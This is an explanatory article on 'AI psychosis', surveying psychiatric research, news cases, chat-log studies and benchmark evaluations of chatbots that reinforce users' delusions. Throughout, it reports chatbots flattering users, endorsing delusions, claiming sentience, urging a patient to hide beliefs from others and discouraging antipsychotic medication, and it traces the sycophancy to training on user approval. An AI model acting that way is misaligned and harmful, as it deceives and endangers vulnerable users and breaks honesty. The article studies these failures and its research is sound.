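# "AI psychosis": psychiatrists and researchers on chatbots that reinforce delusions, and the use of Reddit forums as evidence

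## Where the term "AI psychosis" came from

"AI psychosis" is a popular label for delusions, and sometimes broader psychotic or manic episodes, that begin or get worse during heavy use of an AI chatbot. No diagnostic manual lists it. The chatbots involved, mainly OpenAI's ChatGPT, run on large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to produce plausible replies to users' messages. Psychiatrists disagree about how often chatbots contribute to such episodes, whether they can start one in a healthy person, and whether the term is a good one.

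Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, marked by delusions, hallucinations (seeing or hearing things that are not there) and disorganised thought. It occurs in several illnesses and has many triggers. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, named drug use, trauma, sleep deprivation, fever and schizophrenia in *What is ‘AI psychosis’ and how can ChatGPT affect your mental health?* (2025), a Washington Post explainer published in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

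A delusion is a false belief that resists contrary evidence and is not ordinary in the person's culture or subculture. For example, a man may be certain that a newsreader is sending him coded messages, and treat the station's denial as further proof. Psychiatrists sort delusions by theme. This man has a delusion of reference, the belief that ordinary events carry a private meaning. A patient with a delusion of persecution believes that somebody intends to harm them, and one with a delusion of grandeur believes that they have a special power or mission.

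Mania is a period of abnormally high energy and elevated or irritable mood, and it can include delusions. A student who sleeps three hours a night for a week, talks over everyone and puts all her savings into a sudden business idea may well be manic.

"Sycophancy" is a term from AI research, not medicine, for a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when that makes its answers less accurate. For example, a chatbot might call a mediocre business plan visionary when the user has asked for an honest opinion.

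### The 2023 editorial

The worry is older than the label. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University Hospital in Denmark, tried out ChatGPT after its release in late 2022 and came away with a "gut feeling" that it could be risky for people prone to delusions, as he recalls in Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. In August 2023 he set this down in an editorial for the journal *Schizophrenia Bulletin*, entitled *Will Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots Generate Delusions in Individuals Prone to Psychosis?*

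Østergaard argued that chatbot replies are so lifelike that users easily get the impression of a real person at the other end, even though they know there isn't one. He thought it likely that this "cognitive dissonance" would fuel delusions in people with a raised propensity to psychosis. Futurism's *People Are Becoming Obsessed with ChatGPT and Spiraling Into Severe Delusions* (2025) quotes the passage. He also argued that few users understand how the technology arrives at its answers, which leaves room for speculation and paranoia. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, highlights this second reason too.

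To show clinicians what they might meet, he wrote statements by imaginary patients. One believes that a foreign intelligence agency is spying on him through the chatbot (a delusion of persecution). Another concludes from the wording of a series of answers that the chatbot is writing to her personally, with a message she is not allowed to pass on (a delusion of reference). A third has been up all night with the chatbot and has just emailed Al Gore a hypothesis for carbon reduction that the patient believes will save the planet (a delusion of grandeur).

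All of this was conjecture. Dolan (2025) points out in *ChatGPT psychosis?* that there were no verified cases at the time, and Østergaard's only practical advice was for clinicians to get to know the technology. In *Chatbots and delusions* (2025), an editorial on mania, he later described the concern of 2023 as "merely based on speculation". The conjecture concerned only people prone to psychosis.

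### How the conjecture became a public concern

For almost two years little came of it. Then, on 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and users noticed within days that the chatbot had begun to flatter them. OpenAI started withdrawing the update on 28 April. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company called the withdrawn version "overly flattering or agreeable" and said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

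On 2 May, OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which attributes the fault to how the company trains its models. In the last stage of training, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the company adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. People tend to click thumbs-up on answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal, together with other changes that had each looked beneficial alone, weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

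Before launch, OpenAI had no test that tracked sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. It conceded that the update had gone beyond flattery to validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. It said this raised concerns about mental health, but did not use the word "delusion" in either statement.

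The April update to GPT-4o was in general use for only a few days, so it cannot by itself explain obsessions that built up over weeks or months. But OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". The update probably exaggerated a tendency the model already had and kept afterward, and it gave the public a word for that tendency, "sycophancy", just as the first stories of delusion were appearing.

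*Rolling Stone* published the first widely read article on such cases on 4 May, drawing on a Reddit thread in which people described what had happened to their partners and relatives. According to Tangermann's summary in *ChatGPT Users Are Developing Bizarre Delusions*, a 41-year-old mother told the magazine that her marriage had ended after her husband became obsessed with his conversations with ChatGPT. When they met at a courthouse during the divorce, he told her about a conspiracy involving soap on food. Another interviewee's partner believed that ChatGPT had given him blueprints for a teleporter. Tangermann, like others after him, linked the stories to the update that OpenAI had just withdrawn.

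Two longer investigations followed in June. Futurism, a technology news site, collected accounts from friends and relatives, some of whom supplied screenshots. One man called the chatbot "Mama", posted about being the messiah of a new AI religion and wore what looked like a shaman's robes. Another had asked for help with a screenplay and within weeks believed that he and the AI had a mission to save the planet from climate disaster. His case is close to Østergaard's invented patient with the email to Al Gore, but world-saving missions are a common theme of grandiose delusions, so some similarity is to be expected. A woman with schizophrenia who had been stable on medication for years announced that the chatbot had told her she was not schizophrenic, then stopped taking her medication.

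Futurism's reporters showed the transcripts to psychiatrists. Nina Vasan of Stanford University called the replies "incredibly sycophantic" and thought they were making the delusions worse. Ragy Girgis, a specialist in psychosis at Columbia University, said nobody should feed a psychotic person's ideas in this way, and compared the chatbot to a wind that fans a fire already burning. Worried families had picked out the conversations, so the psychiatrists were judging how ChatGPT responded in bad cases, not how it usually responded.

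A few days later *The New York Times* reported on Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant who had used ChatGPT for office work. Its replies changed in tone after he asked about simulation theory, the idea that reality is an illusion run by some outside intelligence. According to eWeek's summary, *Inside the AI Conversations Pushing People to the Brink*, the replies described him as one of the "Breakers", souls planted in false systems to wake others, and suggested that he leave his friends and family. Dolan adds that at the peak Torres spent up to 16 hours a day in conversation with ChatGPT, and that he read in one exchange that he would be able to fly if he believed it completely. He eventually realised that something was wrong and stepped back. The *Times* article also prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy and OpenAI.

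The evidence had so far come from families and journalists. That summer a clinician, Sakata, wrote on X that he had seen a dozen people hospitalised after "losing touch with reality because of AI", as Dupré reported in *Research Psychiatrist Warns He’s Seeing a Wave of AI Psychosis*. He was more cautious with the Washington Post, saying he had admitted twelve people that year for psychosis *following* excessive time with AI. Most told him about their AI use themselves and showed him the chats. For the others, relatives described how the patient had used AI to develop a deeply held theory before the psychotic break. Retellings tended to drop the more cautious wording. One later article in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports about harm from AI, described him as treating twelve patients hospitalised "because of AI-induced psychosis".

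Sakata's dozen cases are better evidence than a forum post because a psychiatrist had examined the patients and, in most cases, seen their conversations with chatbots. But they come from one doctor, and nobody can calculate a rate from them without knowing how many of his other patients with psychosis, or how many people in San Francisco who never became ill, used chatbots just as heavily.

### Østergaard's follow-up

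By then Østergaard had returned to the subject in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions: From Guesswork to Emerging Cases*, published in *Acta Psychiatrica Scandinavica* in August 2025. He wrote that since 2023 he had been receiving emails from chatbot users, their relatives and journalists. Many described very long sessions in which an odd idea became a firm belief. Monthly views of the old editorial had also risen, from roughly 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June 2025.

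Page views measure interest in the editorial rather than illness. Futurism quoted the editorial by name in June, and that alone must have sent it many readers. News coverage is a likelier explanation for the jump than the sycophantic update. Dolan notes that the jump coincided with the update, but OpenAI had withdrawn it before May began. The emails are a little more informative, although most people who write in about a warning think it came true.

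Østergaard's new editorial also gave a more definite mechanism. It focused on sycophancy, whereas in 2023 he had focused on the strangeness of talking to something that seems human. Developers train chatbots on user feedback, and because users reward agreement, the chatbots learn to confirm what users tell them. Suppose a person prone to psychosis types in a slightly improbable thought and the chatbot supports it. The person's next thought builds on that one and goes a little further, and the chatbot supports it too. After enough rounds, the person may hold an outright delusion. Østergaard linked this to theories that psychosis comes from giving too much weight to evidence for a belief and too little to evidence against it.

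In *Chatbots and delusions* he suggested that chatbots worsen mania by a different route, mainly through mood and pace and only secondarily through belief. The chatbot mirrors the user's elation, keeps up with racing thoughts, goes along with sexual impulses and is available all night. To try this out, he opened a free ChatGPT account and pretended to be at least mildly manic. The chatbot encouraged him, drafted a flirtatious message to a waitress and wrote a pitch for a cryptocurrency whose value would follow the planets. He admitted that this was a single conversation and that he may have steered the chatbot's replies, so it illustrates his suggestion but is weak evidence for it.

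He wanted clinicians to write up cases, with the patient's consent, so that the field would no longer depend on press stories. The first reports from clinical practice followed within months, including *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta, Raghavan and colleagues, 2025). He also wanted researchers to interview people who had been through such delusions, to learn what the experience was like and generate ideas about how the delusions develop. Finally, he called for controlled experiments that vary how readily a chatbot agrees and measure the effects on volunteers' thoughts, mood and brain activity. "Personally, I'm quite certain that there is a causal relationship," he told Aarhus University, but he added that his opinion was "quite uninteresting" until somebody had tested it.

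### Who coined the phrase

The evidence favours accounts that date the term "AI psychosis" to the press coverage of mid-2025 over those that say Østergaard introduced it in 2023. The title of his 2023 editorial refers to delusions in people prone to psychosis, and the passages that journalists and psychiatrists have quoted from it do not contain the phrase. His 2025 follow-up also uses "delusions" in its title. More careful writers credit him only with the idea. *The Parallel Consultation* says he hypothesised the effect, and Pierre and colleagues write that he "presaged" it.

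In May and June 2025 the usual expression was "ChatGPT-induced psychosis", which Futurism reported along with a ruder term for rambling online posts, "AI schizoposting". At the end of June a Futurism headline used "ChatGPT psychosis". By August posts about "AI psychosis" were going viral, and The Philadelphia Inquirer compared the phrase to "doomscrolling", another term that spread online. On 23 September O'Toole (2025), in *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder*, told the American Dialect Society's mailing list that the term "has emerged recently".

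Nobody seems to know who first used the term "AI psychosis". In *What is 'AI Psychosis'?*, a 2026 essay on his own website, Lehrer concludes that Østergaard received credit for the term retroactively and that no single person or outlet can claim it. A personal essay is weak evidence, but his conclusion fits the dated examples.

James MacCabe, a professor of psychosis studies at King's College London, objected to the term in September 2025, saying that the cases involve delusions but few other symptoms of psychosis. Popular use became broader still. By the spring of 2026, when Lehrer attended an event in the United States billed as the "AI Psychosis Summit", people were also using the phrase as a joke, or for any relationship with a chatbot that they considered unhealthy.

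## The case that chatbots worsen delusions and can start them

The loosely used term "AI psychosis" covers two serious claims. The weaker is that chatbots worsen delusions in people who already have them or are starting to develop them. The stronger is that a chatbot can set off delusions in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) call a chatbot that worsens existing symptoms an "amplifier" and one that sets off new symptoms a "catalyst", terms they take from a typology by Matthew Flathers and colleagues. A chatbot may also be just the "object" of a delusion, as when a patient believes that spies are watching him through it.

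Chatbots can respond to a user's delusions, unlike the radios, televisions and satellites that featured in earlier delusions and to which a sceptic may compare them. A man who thinks a newsreader is sending him coded messages has to work out the code himself. Augustin and colleagues describe a user who asked ChatGPT to check a receipt for Chinese food for hidden messages. ChatGPT agreed that it needed a "full forensic-textual glyph analysis" and claimed to find references to his mother, an ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic sigil. A friend would have objected or lost interest, but the chatbot supplied new material for the delusion and could have continued for hours.

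### From practical use to acting on a delusion

Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and his colleagues have proposed an explanation for how chatbots might fuel delusions. Their 2025 preprint drew on 17 cases from news articles (Sapatkin, 2025, *How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis*), and the 2026 version in *The Lancet Psychiatry* covers 20. Some of the people believed they had experienced a spiritual awakening or discovered a hidden truth. Others thought the AI was sentient or divine, or that it loved them.

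The pathway starts when someone asks a chatbot for help with practical tasks such as emails or homework, gets good answers and comes to trust it. For this to contribute to delusions, the trust must carry over from tasks where the user can check the answer to questions where nobody can. That seems plausible, but hundreds of millions of people use chatbots for practical tasks and come to no harm, so this step cannot explain who becomes ill.

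The user then raises personal, emotional or philosophical questions, and the conversation keeps returning to whatever matters most to them. Morrin and colleagues describe a "slippery slope" in which the chatbot amplifies a theme, the user becomes more engaged, and the theme becomes entrenched. They think this happens because chatbots are designed "to maximize engagement and validation." Whatever the companies intended, the argument requires only that a chatbot tends to agree and elaborate, which researchers can check against transcripts.

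In the next stage, which the researchers call epistemic drift, the user increasingly tests ideas against the chatbot's replies instead of other people's opinions, and moves away from shared reality in small steps. These small steps may also get past the chatbot's safeguards, because a claim that would trigger a warning if it appeared suddenly can go unnoticed after a long build-up. This explanation depends on the user treating the chatbot's approval as evidence and on nobody else correcting the belief. It also depends on the chatbot causing the change. A person who is becoming manic for some other reason will also write more, sleep less and propose stranger ideas, and the transcript could look much the same.

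Finally the user acts on the belief, perhaps by stopping medication or contacting the authorities. Journalists mostly hear about people who have reached this point. Since Morrin and colleagues built the pathway from such cases, we cannot use it to estimate how many users go through the earlier stages but give up the belief before acting on it.

Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) are more cautious than some of the headlines. In *Delusions by design?*, a short summary of their work, they conclude that the evidence so far points to chatbots reinforcing delusions, not causing new cases of schizophrenia. Morrin told Scientific American (*Truth, Romance and the Divine*) that the cases showed clear delusions but no hallucinations or disordered thought. This leaves open whether chatbots can start delusions, because a person can have a manic or brief delusional episode without having schizophrenia.

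### The feedback loop

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) takes its name from an old psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. It proposes a loop like Østergaard's, in which each round of agreement encourages a bolder claim, but adds an effect on the chatbot. The model generates each reply from the conversation so far, including the user's messages. If a user keeps writing that his colleagues are plotting against him, that conversation fills with suspicion, including the model's own earlier agreement.

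The loop relies on the user's confirmation bias, the common preference for information that supports what one already believes. This bias should be stronger in people with psychosis, who tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence. The loop also requires the chatbot to adapt to the user instead of holding its position. If all this is right, long conversations should be riskier than short ones.

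To try out the idea, Dohnány and colleagues ran 300 simulated conversations of ten turns about a worrying event at work. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played a user with a given level of paranoia, and another played the chatbot. Paranoia in each increased paranoia in the other. However, the researchers assigned the chatbot one of six personas, some of which reinforced paranoia, and no people took part in the conversations. The researchers describe many aspects of their proposal as speculative, though two of them report seeing similar dynamics in their own patients with emerging psychosis and mania.

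*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects to the comparison with folie à deux because, in the classic condition, a psychotic person passes a delusion to someone who is not psychotic, and a chatbot is not psychotic. This is a fair criticism of the name, but it does little to weaken the case for the mechanism. The loop requires only that the chatbot's output shift toward the user's beliefs, and Dohnány and colleagues say they use words like "belief" for chatbots only as shorthand.

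### A student with no psychiatric history

The most detailed clinical evidence that chatbots can start delusions comes from one patient, a Danish student in his twenties. Østergaard and the student's psychiatrist described the case in a preprint in August 2026. Neither the student nor his family had a history of mental illness, and he drank only occasionally and took no drugs. He had used ChatGPT for everyday tasks and his master's thesis. About three months before he was hospitalized, he uploaded some 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. "It felt as though it knew me," he said later, and he began writing to it much more.

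Over the next four weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement, "the Herd", with roots in a force as old as the universe. The United States was imposing tariffs at the time, and he thought he could protect Europe by predicting the stock market. In the chat log, ChatGPT praised these ideas, connected them to world events and urged him to keep them from people who did not understand him.

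His family first noticed a change about eight weeks before his admission, when he was elated and unusually talkative on a trip. He improved slightly, then got worse. He spent two days roaming the grounds of the Danish parliament until the security service asked him to leave, and he offered his help to several prominent politicians. His family took him to a psychiatric emergency department. He agreed to admission but became agitated on the ward, and doctors detained him and sedated him by injection. He kept writing to ChatGPT in hospital, and its replies continued to confirm his beliefs. He left on the fifth day and never took the prescribed antipsychotic. Seven months later he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

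The hospital had paid little attention to the chatbot. About six months after his discharge, the man read a newspaper article that described American cases and said the paper had found none in Denmark. He contacted the journalist. His psychiatrist then read the whole chat log and saw how grandiose the delusions had been. The final diagnosis was a single manic episode with psychotic symptoms.

This case is stronger than most because the heavy use began before anyone noticed symptoms, and a smartwatch recorded about eight hours of sleep a night, which makes sleep loss an unlikely cause. But he was also under severe strain. He had a thesis to finish, a close relative was dying, both his parents had just learned they were seriously ill, and a foot injury kept him from exercising. A first manic episode often comes in a person's twenties, with or without a chatbot. Uploading the diary may also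 have been an early sign of the illness.

He also seemed to improve on the ward while ChatGPT was still confirming his delusions, which counts slightly against the theory. But he later admitted that he was still psychotic when he left and had known what to say to get out.

Østergaard and his co-author acknowledge that they cannot know what would have happened without ChatGPT, but they agree with the patient, who is certain he would not have become ill. The case makes it believable that chatbots can start delusions, though one patient under this much stress cannot establish it.

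Other published cases have more obvious explanations. The 26-year-old woman in *You're Not Crazy* was taking an antidepressant and a stimulant, and had what she called a "36-hour sleep deficit", when she became convinced that she could talk to her dead brother through ChatGPT. GPT-4o's replies included a warning that it could not replace him, but also a claim that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. Three months later, after her psychiatrist had stopped her antipsychotic and restarted the other drugs, she lost sleep while travelling and the delusions came back. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Her doctors concede that this second episode supports the view that the chatbot's role was coincidental, because it arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement. Based on the earlier logs, they still think the chatbot helped to form her delusions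 the first time.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a patient who had taken about 10 grams of dried magic mushrooms with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and then slept roughly five hours in six nights. The transcript begins after he took the drugs, and Shah and Morrin think the drugs are the more likely cause. But GPT-4o discouraged him from taking olanzapine, an antipsychotic, and he refused it in the emergency department, citing advice from a chatbot. When he asked what mania was, its answer included "You're not broken. You're expanding". This supports the modest claim, because a chatbot can get in the way of treating an illness that it did not cause. The patient's own account also fits the start of Morrin's pathway, since he trusted AI after using it reliably at home and at work for years.

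### What the chat logs contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on the chat logs of 19 people, 391,562 messages in all. A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which user and chatbot build up a false belief together. Some participants volunteered through a survey about how chatbots might unintentionally cause harm. Others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people harmed by chatbots. About four in five of the chats were with GPT-4o.

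The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, such as "the chatbot claims to be sentient" or "the user expresses a delusion". There were too many messages to label by hand, so they used Google's Gemini 3 Flash and compared 560 of its decisions with their own. The model matched the majority human judgement 78% of the time. It scored 0.57 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, close to the human raters' 0.61 agreement with each other on a similar measure. That is good enough for broad patterns, but agreement on some individual codes was very poor.

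Most chatbot messages showed signs of sycophancy. The paper gives the share as more than 80% in one place and more than 70% in another. Either figure sounds worse than it is, because the category includes restating what the user said, which good therapists also do. More worryingly, 37.5% of chatbot messages attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas. In 21.2%, the chatbot implied or claimed that it was sentient, and this happened in every log but one. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages.

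The order of messages fits a feedback loop. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations also continued more than 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. These are correlations, and users who were already deeply involved may have both prompted such claims and kept talking.

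These percentages don't measure how often chatbots harm their users. The participants came forward because they or their families believed a chatbot had hurt them, and the researchers then excluded logs without evidence of delusions. Calculating a rate of harm would require the number of people who used chatbots just as heavily and stayed well. The study included no logs from such people, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT flattered them less.

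### How models answer delusional users

Researchers can directly test how chatbots respond to signs of psychosis. In a March 2026 *JAMA Psychiatry* study, Elaine Shen and colleagues gave three versions of ChatGPT 79 statements that suggested psychosis and 79 neutral ones of similar length. Two clinicians rated the replies for appropriateness. According to Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026), the odds of a less appropriate rating were 43 times as high for psychotic prompts as for neutral ones in the free version, and about nine times as high in GPT-5 Auto, a newer paid version.

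Those ratios are very large because almost any reply to a neutral prompt is appropriate, so the comparison group had few failures. They do not mean that 43 times as many replies were bad. The test also stopped after one message, so it could not show whether delusions would escalate over a longer conversation.

For *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Another language model, Kimi K2, played a user with conspiratorial, manic or pseudoscientific ideas, and research assistants graded every reply. In the ordinary chat window, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5, though GPT-5 was still sycophantic and rarely pushed back. The team also tested both models through the API, which programmers use and most researchers rely on. There, GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly as in the chat window, and one model's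 behaviour reversed completely between tests two months apart. API results may therefore not reflect well what ordinary users see.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test on real patients' conversations. It reuses logs from 18 people who had been through delusional spirals. The researchers took excerpts of up to 20 messages, gave each model the conversation up to a user's message, and had GPT-5.1 judge the reply. The table's "delusional" category covers endorsing delusions, claiming sentience, exaggerating the chatbot's abilities and talking of cosmic awakening.

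| Behaviour in chatbot replies | Original conversations | GPT-4o, tested again | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Sycophantic | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Expressing romantic or platonic attachment | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Facilitating harm | 11.7% | 6.7% | under 1% |

GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, yet it did much better when the researchers ran it again. They had picked these stretches because the replies were harmful, and a fresh attempt will usually be less extreme than the worst examples. The last two columns are therefore the fair comparison, and they still show a large improvement. Not all newer models from other companies improved on GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.1% in the delusional category, and a version of Grok 4.20 scored about 70%.

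Moore and colleagues also found evidence that longer conversations are riskier, as predicted. Adding 100 earlier messages raised the delusional score by about four percentage points. With 350 extra messages, models failed to discourage self-harm 41.1% of the time when replying to a suicidal user, up from 30.0%. The scores in the table come from short extracts, so they probably understate how badly newer models behave at the end of a very long conversation.

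Simulated users cannot show how a chatbot affects a real person. Kimi K2 has no beliefs or sleep to lose, and it escalates because its instructions tell it to. Basing the simulation on real people only partly helps. *AI Psychosis* (2026) built artificial users from real people's Reddit posts because it had no chatbot conversations from those people. The posts show each person's style and concerns, but not how that person reacts to a chatbot. *DelusionEval* uses real messages, but the user's next message is always the one he or she wrote in answer to the original chatbot. It therefore cannot show whether a more sceptical reply would have changed that person's mind or sent them to a more agreeable chatbot.

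## Cause, frequency and the dispute over the name

Chat logs and simulations show what chatbots write to people with delusions, but not whether those people would have become ill anyway. Psychiatrists disagree about whether a chatbot can help bring on an illness or mostly worsens one that has already begun. The most sceptical view is that chatbots are only the newest technology to appear in delusions, and that the same people would once have worried about radio waves.

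Karthik Sarma, a psychiatry resident in San Francisco who co-wrote *You're Not Crazy*, adds that heavy chatbot use may itself be a symptom. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* he mentions a patient with bipolar disorder who takes a lot of showers during manic episodes. The showers are an early sign of the mania, not its cause. Sarma also thinks a chatbot might worsen or hasten an episode that was coming anyway. He thinks one is unlikely to trigger psychosis in a person with no underlying vulnerability, though he says nobody knows for sure.

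A chatbot could help cause psychosis even in someone who was already vulnerable to it. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) applies the stress-vulnerability model, a standard theory in which psychosis begins when stress exceeds what a vulnerable person can cope with. A chatbot could add to the stress by keeping someone awake or by replacing friends who would have objected to a strange idea. Many people have a raised risk all their lives and never fall ill. If one of them becomes psychotic after a month of all-night conversations and would otherwise have stayed well, the chatbot has caused that episode, even though most users could have had the same conversations without harm.

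### Delusions about earlier technologies

*Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* (Bokhari, Osman and colleagues, 2026) traces delusions about technology back to an 1810 account of James Tilly Matthews, who believed that an "air loom" was controlling him with magnetically charged gases. In Slovenian psychiatric records from 1881 to 2000, delusions of influence and control became more common after the arrival of radio and television. At one American outpatient programme, 104 of the 201 patients with delusions between 2016 and 2024 had delusions about technology, and the odds of having them rose by about 15% a year. Doctors have also described delusions about the internet in patients who had never used it.

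This history supports the sceptics' point that a patient who talks about ChatGPT has not necessarily been harmed by it. It is less useful for understanding patients who spent weeks talking to a chatbot. John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, points out in Harvard's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026) that a chatbot, unlike a television, really does talk to them. Bokhari and colleagues accept that a chatbot may sometimes help to shape a delusion as well as supply its theme. They also admit a weakness in the historical argument, which is that people can count any new technology that appears in a delusion as evidence for the argument.

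### What hospital records show

The largest study of patients comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, where 215,712 people received mental health care between December 2022 and mid-April 2026. For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the medical records for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI". They discarded irrelevant matches and patients without a diagnosis of psychosis, which left 73 people. Three raters then read the notes, according to the study's preprint.

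The raters judged that 28 patients had AI psychosis, meaning psychosis linked to their use of a chatbot. That is about one in 7,700 of the people who received mental health care. Another 17 patients had used chatbots for neutral purposes such as finding recipes. The remaining 28 had delusions about AI, but their notes didn't show that they had used a chatbot.

The raters also classified the chatbot's role in each of the 28 AI psychosis cases, using the typology that Torous helped to devise. Лищук (2026) reports in *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые*, an article for the Russian science site N+1, that the chatbot was an amplifier in 18 cases (64%), the object of the delusion in six and a catalyst in three. In the remaining case it was a "co-author", which means that it developed a harmful story with the user over a long exchange.

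Seventeen of the 28 patients (61%) were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with eight of another 28 (29%) who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. The chatbot was rarely a catalyst even though most patients were ill for the first time, because a first episode often builds up over months. Only ten of the 28 cases were not amplifier cases, so at least seven of the 17 first-episode patients were. The raters evidently thought that these people already had symptoms when the chatbot made them worse.

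Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News (*AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode*, 2026) that people in the early stages of psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. That could plausibly lead them to turn to a chatbot and believe it. But the patients with AI psychosis were younger than the others, and younger people may use chatbots more. Doctors may also question a new patient more closely than one they have treated for years. With only 28 people in each group, the difference is suggestive but uncertain.

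The raters relied on what doctors had written down. If nobody asked about chatbots or recorded the answer, the search missed the patient. It could easily have missed the Danish student with the 200-page diary, because his hospital paid little attention to ChatGPT at the time. The study also left out everyone who never sought care or who went to another hospital. The raters could overcount cases too, because a note that a patient "talks to ChatGPT all night" doesn't show whether the talking or the illness came first. Nobody has clinically validated the rating system.

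Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers point to that model's sycophancy. The months after the release made up about 57% of the study period, so about 16 cases would have fallen in them if the cases had been spread evenly. But ChatGPT also gained many users in those months, and from mid-2025 doctors were reading about AI psychosis in the news. Either change would have increased the number of recorded cases even if the chatbot's behaviour had stayed the same.

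In a similar study, *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, Olsen and colleagues searched notes from the psychiatric services of one Danish region for "chatbot" or "ChatGPT" and found 38 patients whose chatbot use might have harmed their mental health. Aarhus University's *New research* puts the number of patients screened at nearly 54,000, so the share is about 0.07%, five times the figure at Vanderbilt. But the Danish researchers counted more kinds of harm, including suicidal thoughts and eating disorders, and required only that harm seemed possible, so the gap does not show that chatbots harm Danes more often than Americans.

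Østergaard, who led the Danish study, calls the 38 patients "the tip of the iceberg". He is probably right that many cases went unrecorded, as happened at Vanderbilt. He also concedes that growing awareness among staff explains part of the increase over time. Some of the patients seemed to benefit from chatbots, using them to understand their symptoms or to feel less lonely. Because the study searched for harm, its results don't show how the benefits and harms compare.

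### A survey of young adults

Surveys can reach people who have never seen a psychiatrist. In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (2026), Buck and Maheux surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They used a standard questionnaire about unusual experiences and the distress they cause. Of the 846 respondents who had used generative AI, 241 scored high enough to be considered at elevated risk of psychosis. A high score is a reason for a proper assessment but does not establish a diagnosis.

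The higher-risk group was no more likely to have tried AI, but 22% used it several times a day, compared with 10% of the lower-risk group. In the higher-risk group, 46% regarded a chatbot as a therapist, compared with 22% of the lower-risk group. A quarter of the higher-risk group agreed that AI "communicates things to me that only I can understand", compared with 8% of the lower-risk group, and 17% agreed that AI gave them facts about how others were working to harm them, compared with 3%.

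Everyone answered once, in July 2025, so the survey cannot show whether heavy chatbot use raises the risk or people at risk use chatbots more. The results are also partly circular, because the questionnaire that sorted people into groups and the questions about AI both cover odd and suspicious thoughts. Agreement with some of the AI questions need not be a sign of illness. In the lower-risk group, 11% agreed that AI systems use people's data to influence world events, which many healthy people would consider a reasonable political opinion.

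The two groups were about equally likely to spend more than half an hour in a typical session, which fits poorly with the idea that very long conversations are the main danger. The higher-risk group started more conversations, but they were not clearly longer. Half an hour is short, though, compared with the all-day sessions in the worst published cases, and the survey was not designed to find such cases.

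### How many users would become ill anyway

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) apply this rate to the company's 800 million weekly users and get about 560,000 people. They note that nobody outside OpenAI has checked the estimate.

OpenAI's 0.07% and Vanderbilt's 0.013% measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that doctors miss four cases out of five. OpenAI looked at conversations from a single week and counted anyone who seemed psychotic or manic, whatever the reason. A woman who has had schizophrenia for twenty years and asks ChatGPT about her persecutors would count, even if the chatbot gave her excellent advice. The Vanderbilt researchers counted patients only if they had a diagnosis of psychosis and raters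 linked it to a chatbot, and they gathered these cases over more than three years. They divided by the number of people in psychiatric care, rather than the number of chatbot users. The Danish share is also 0.07%, but only by coincidence.

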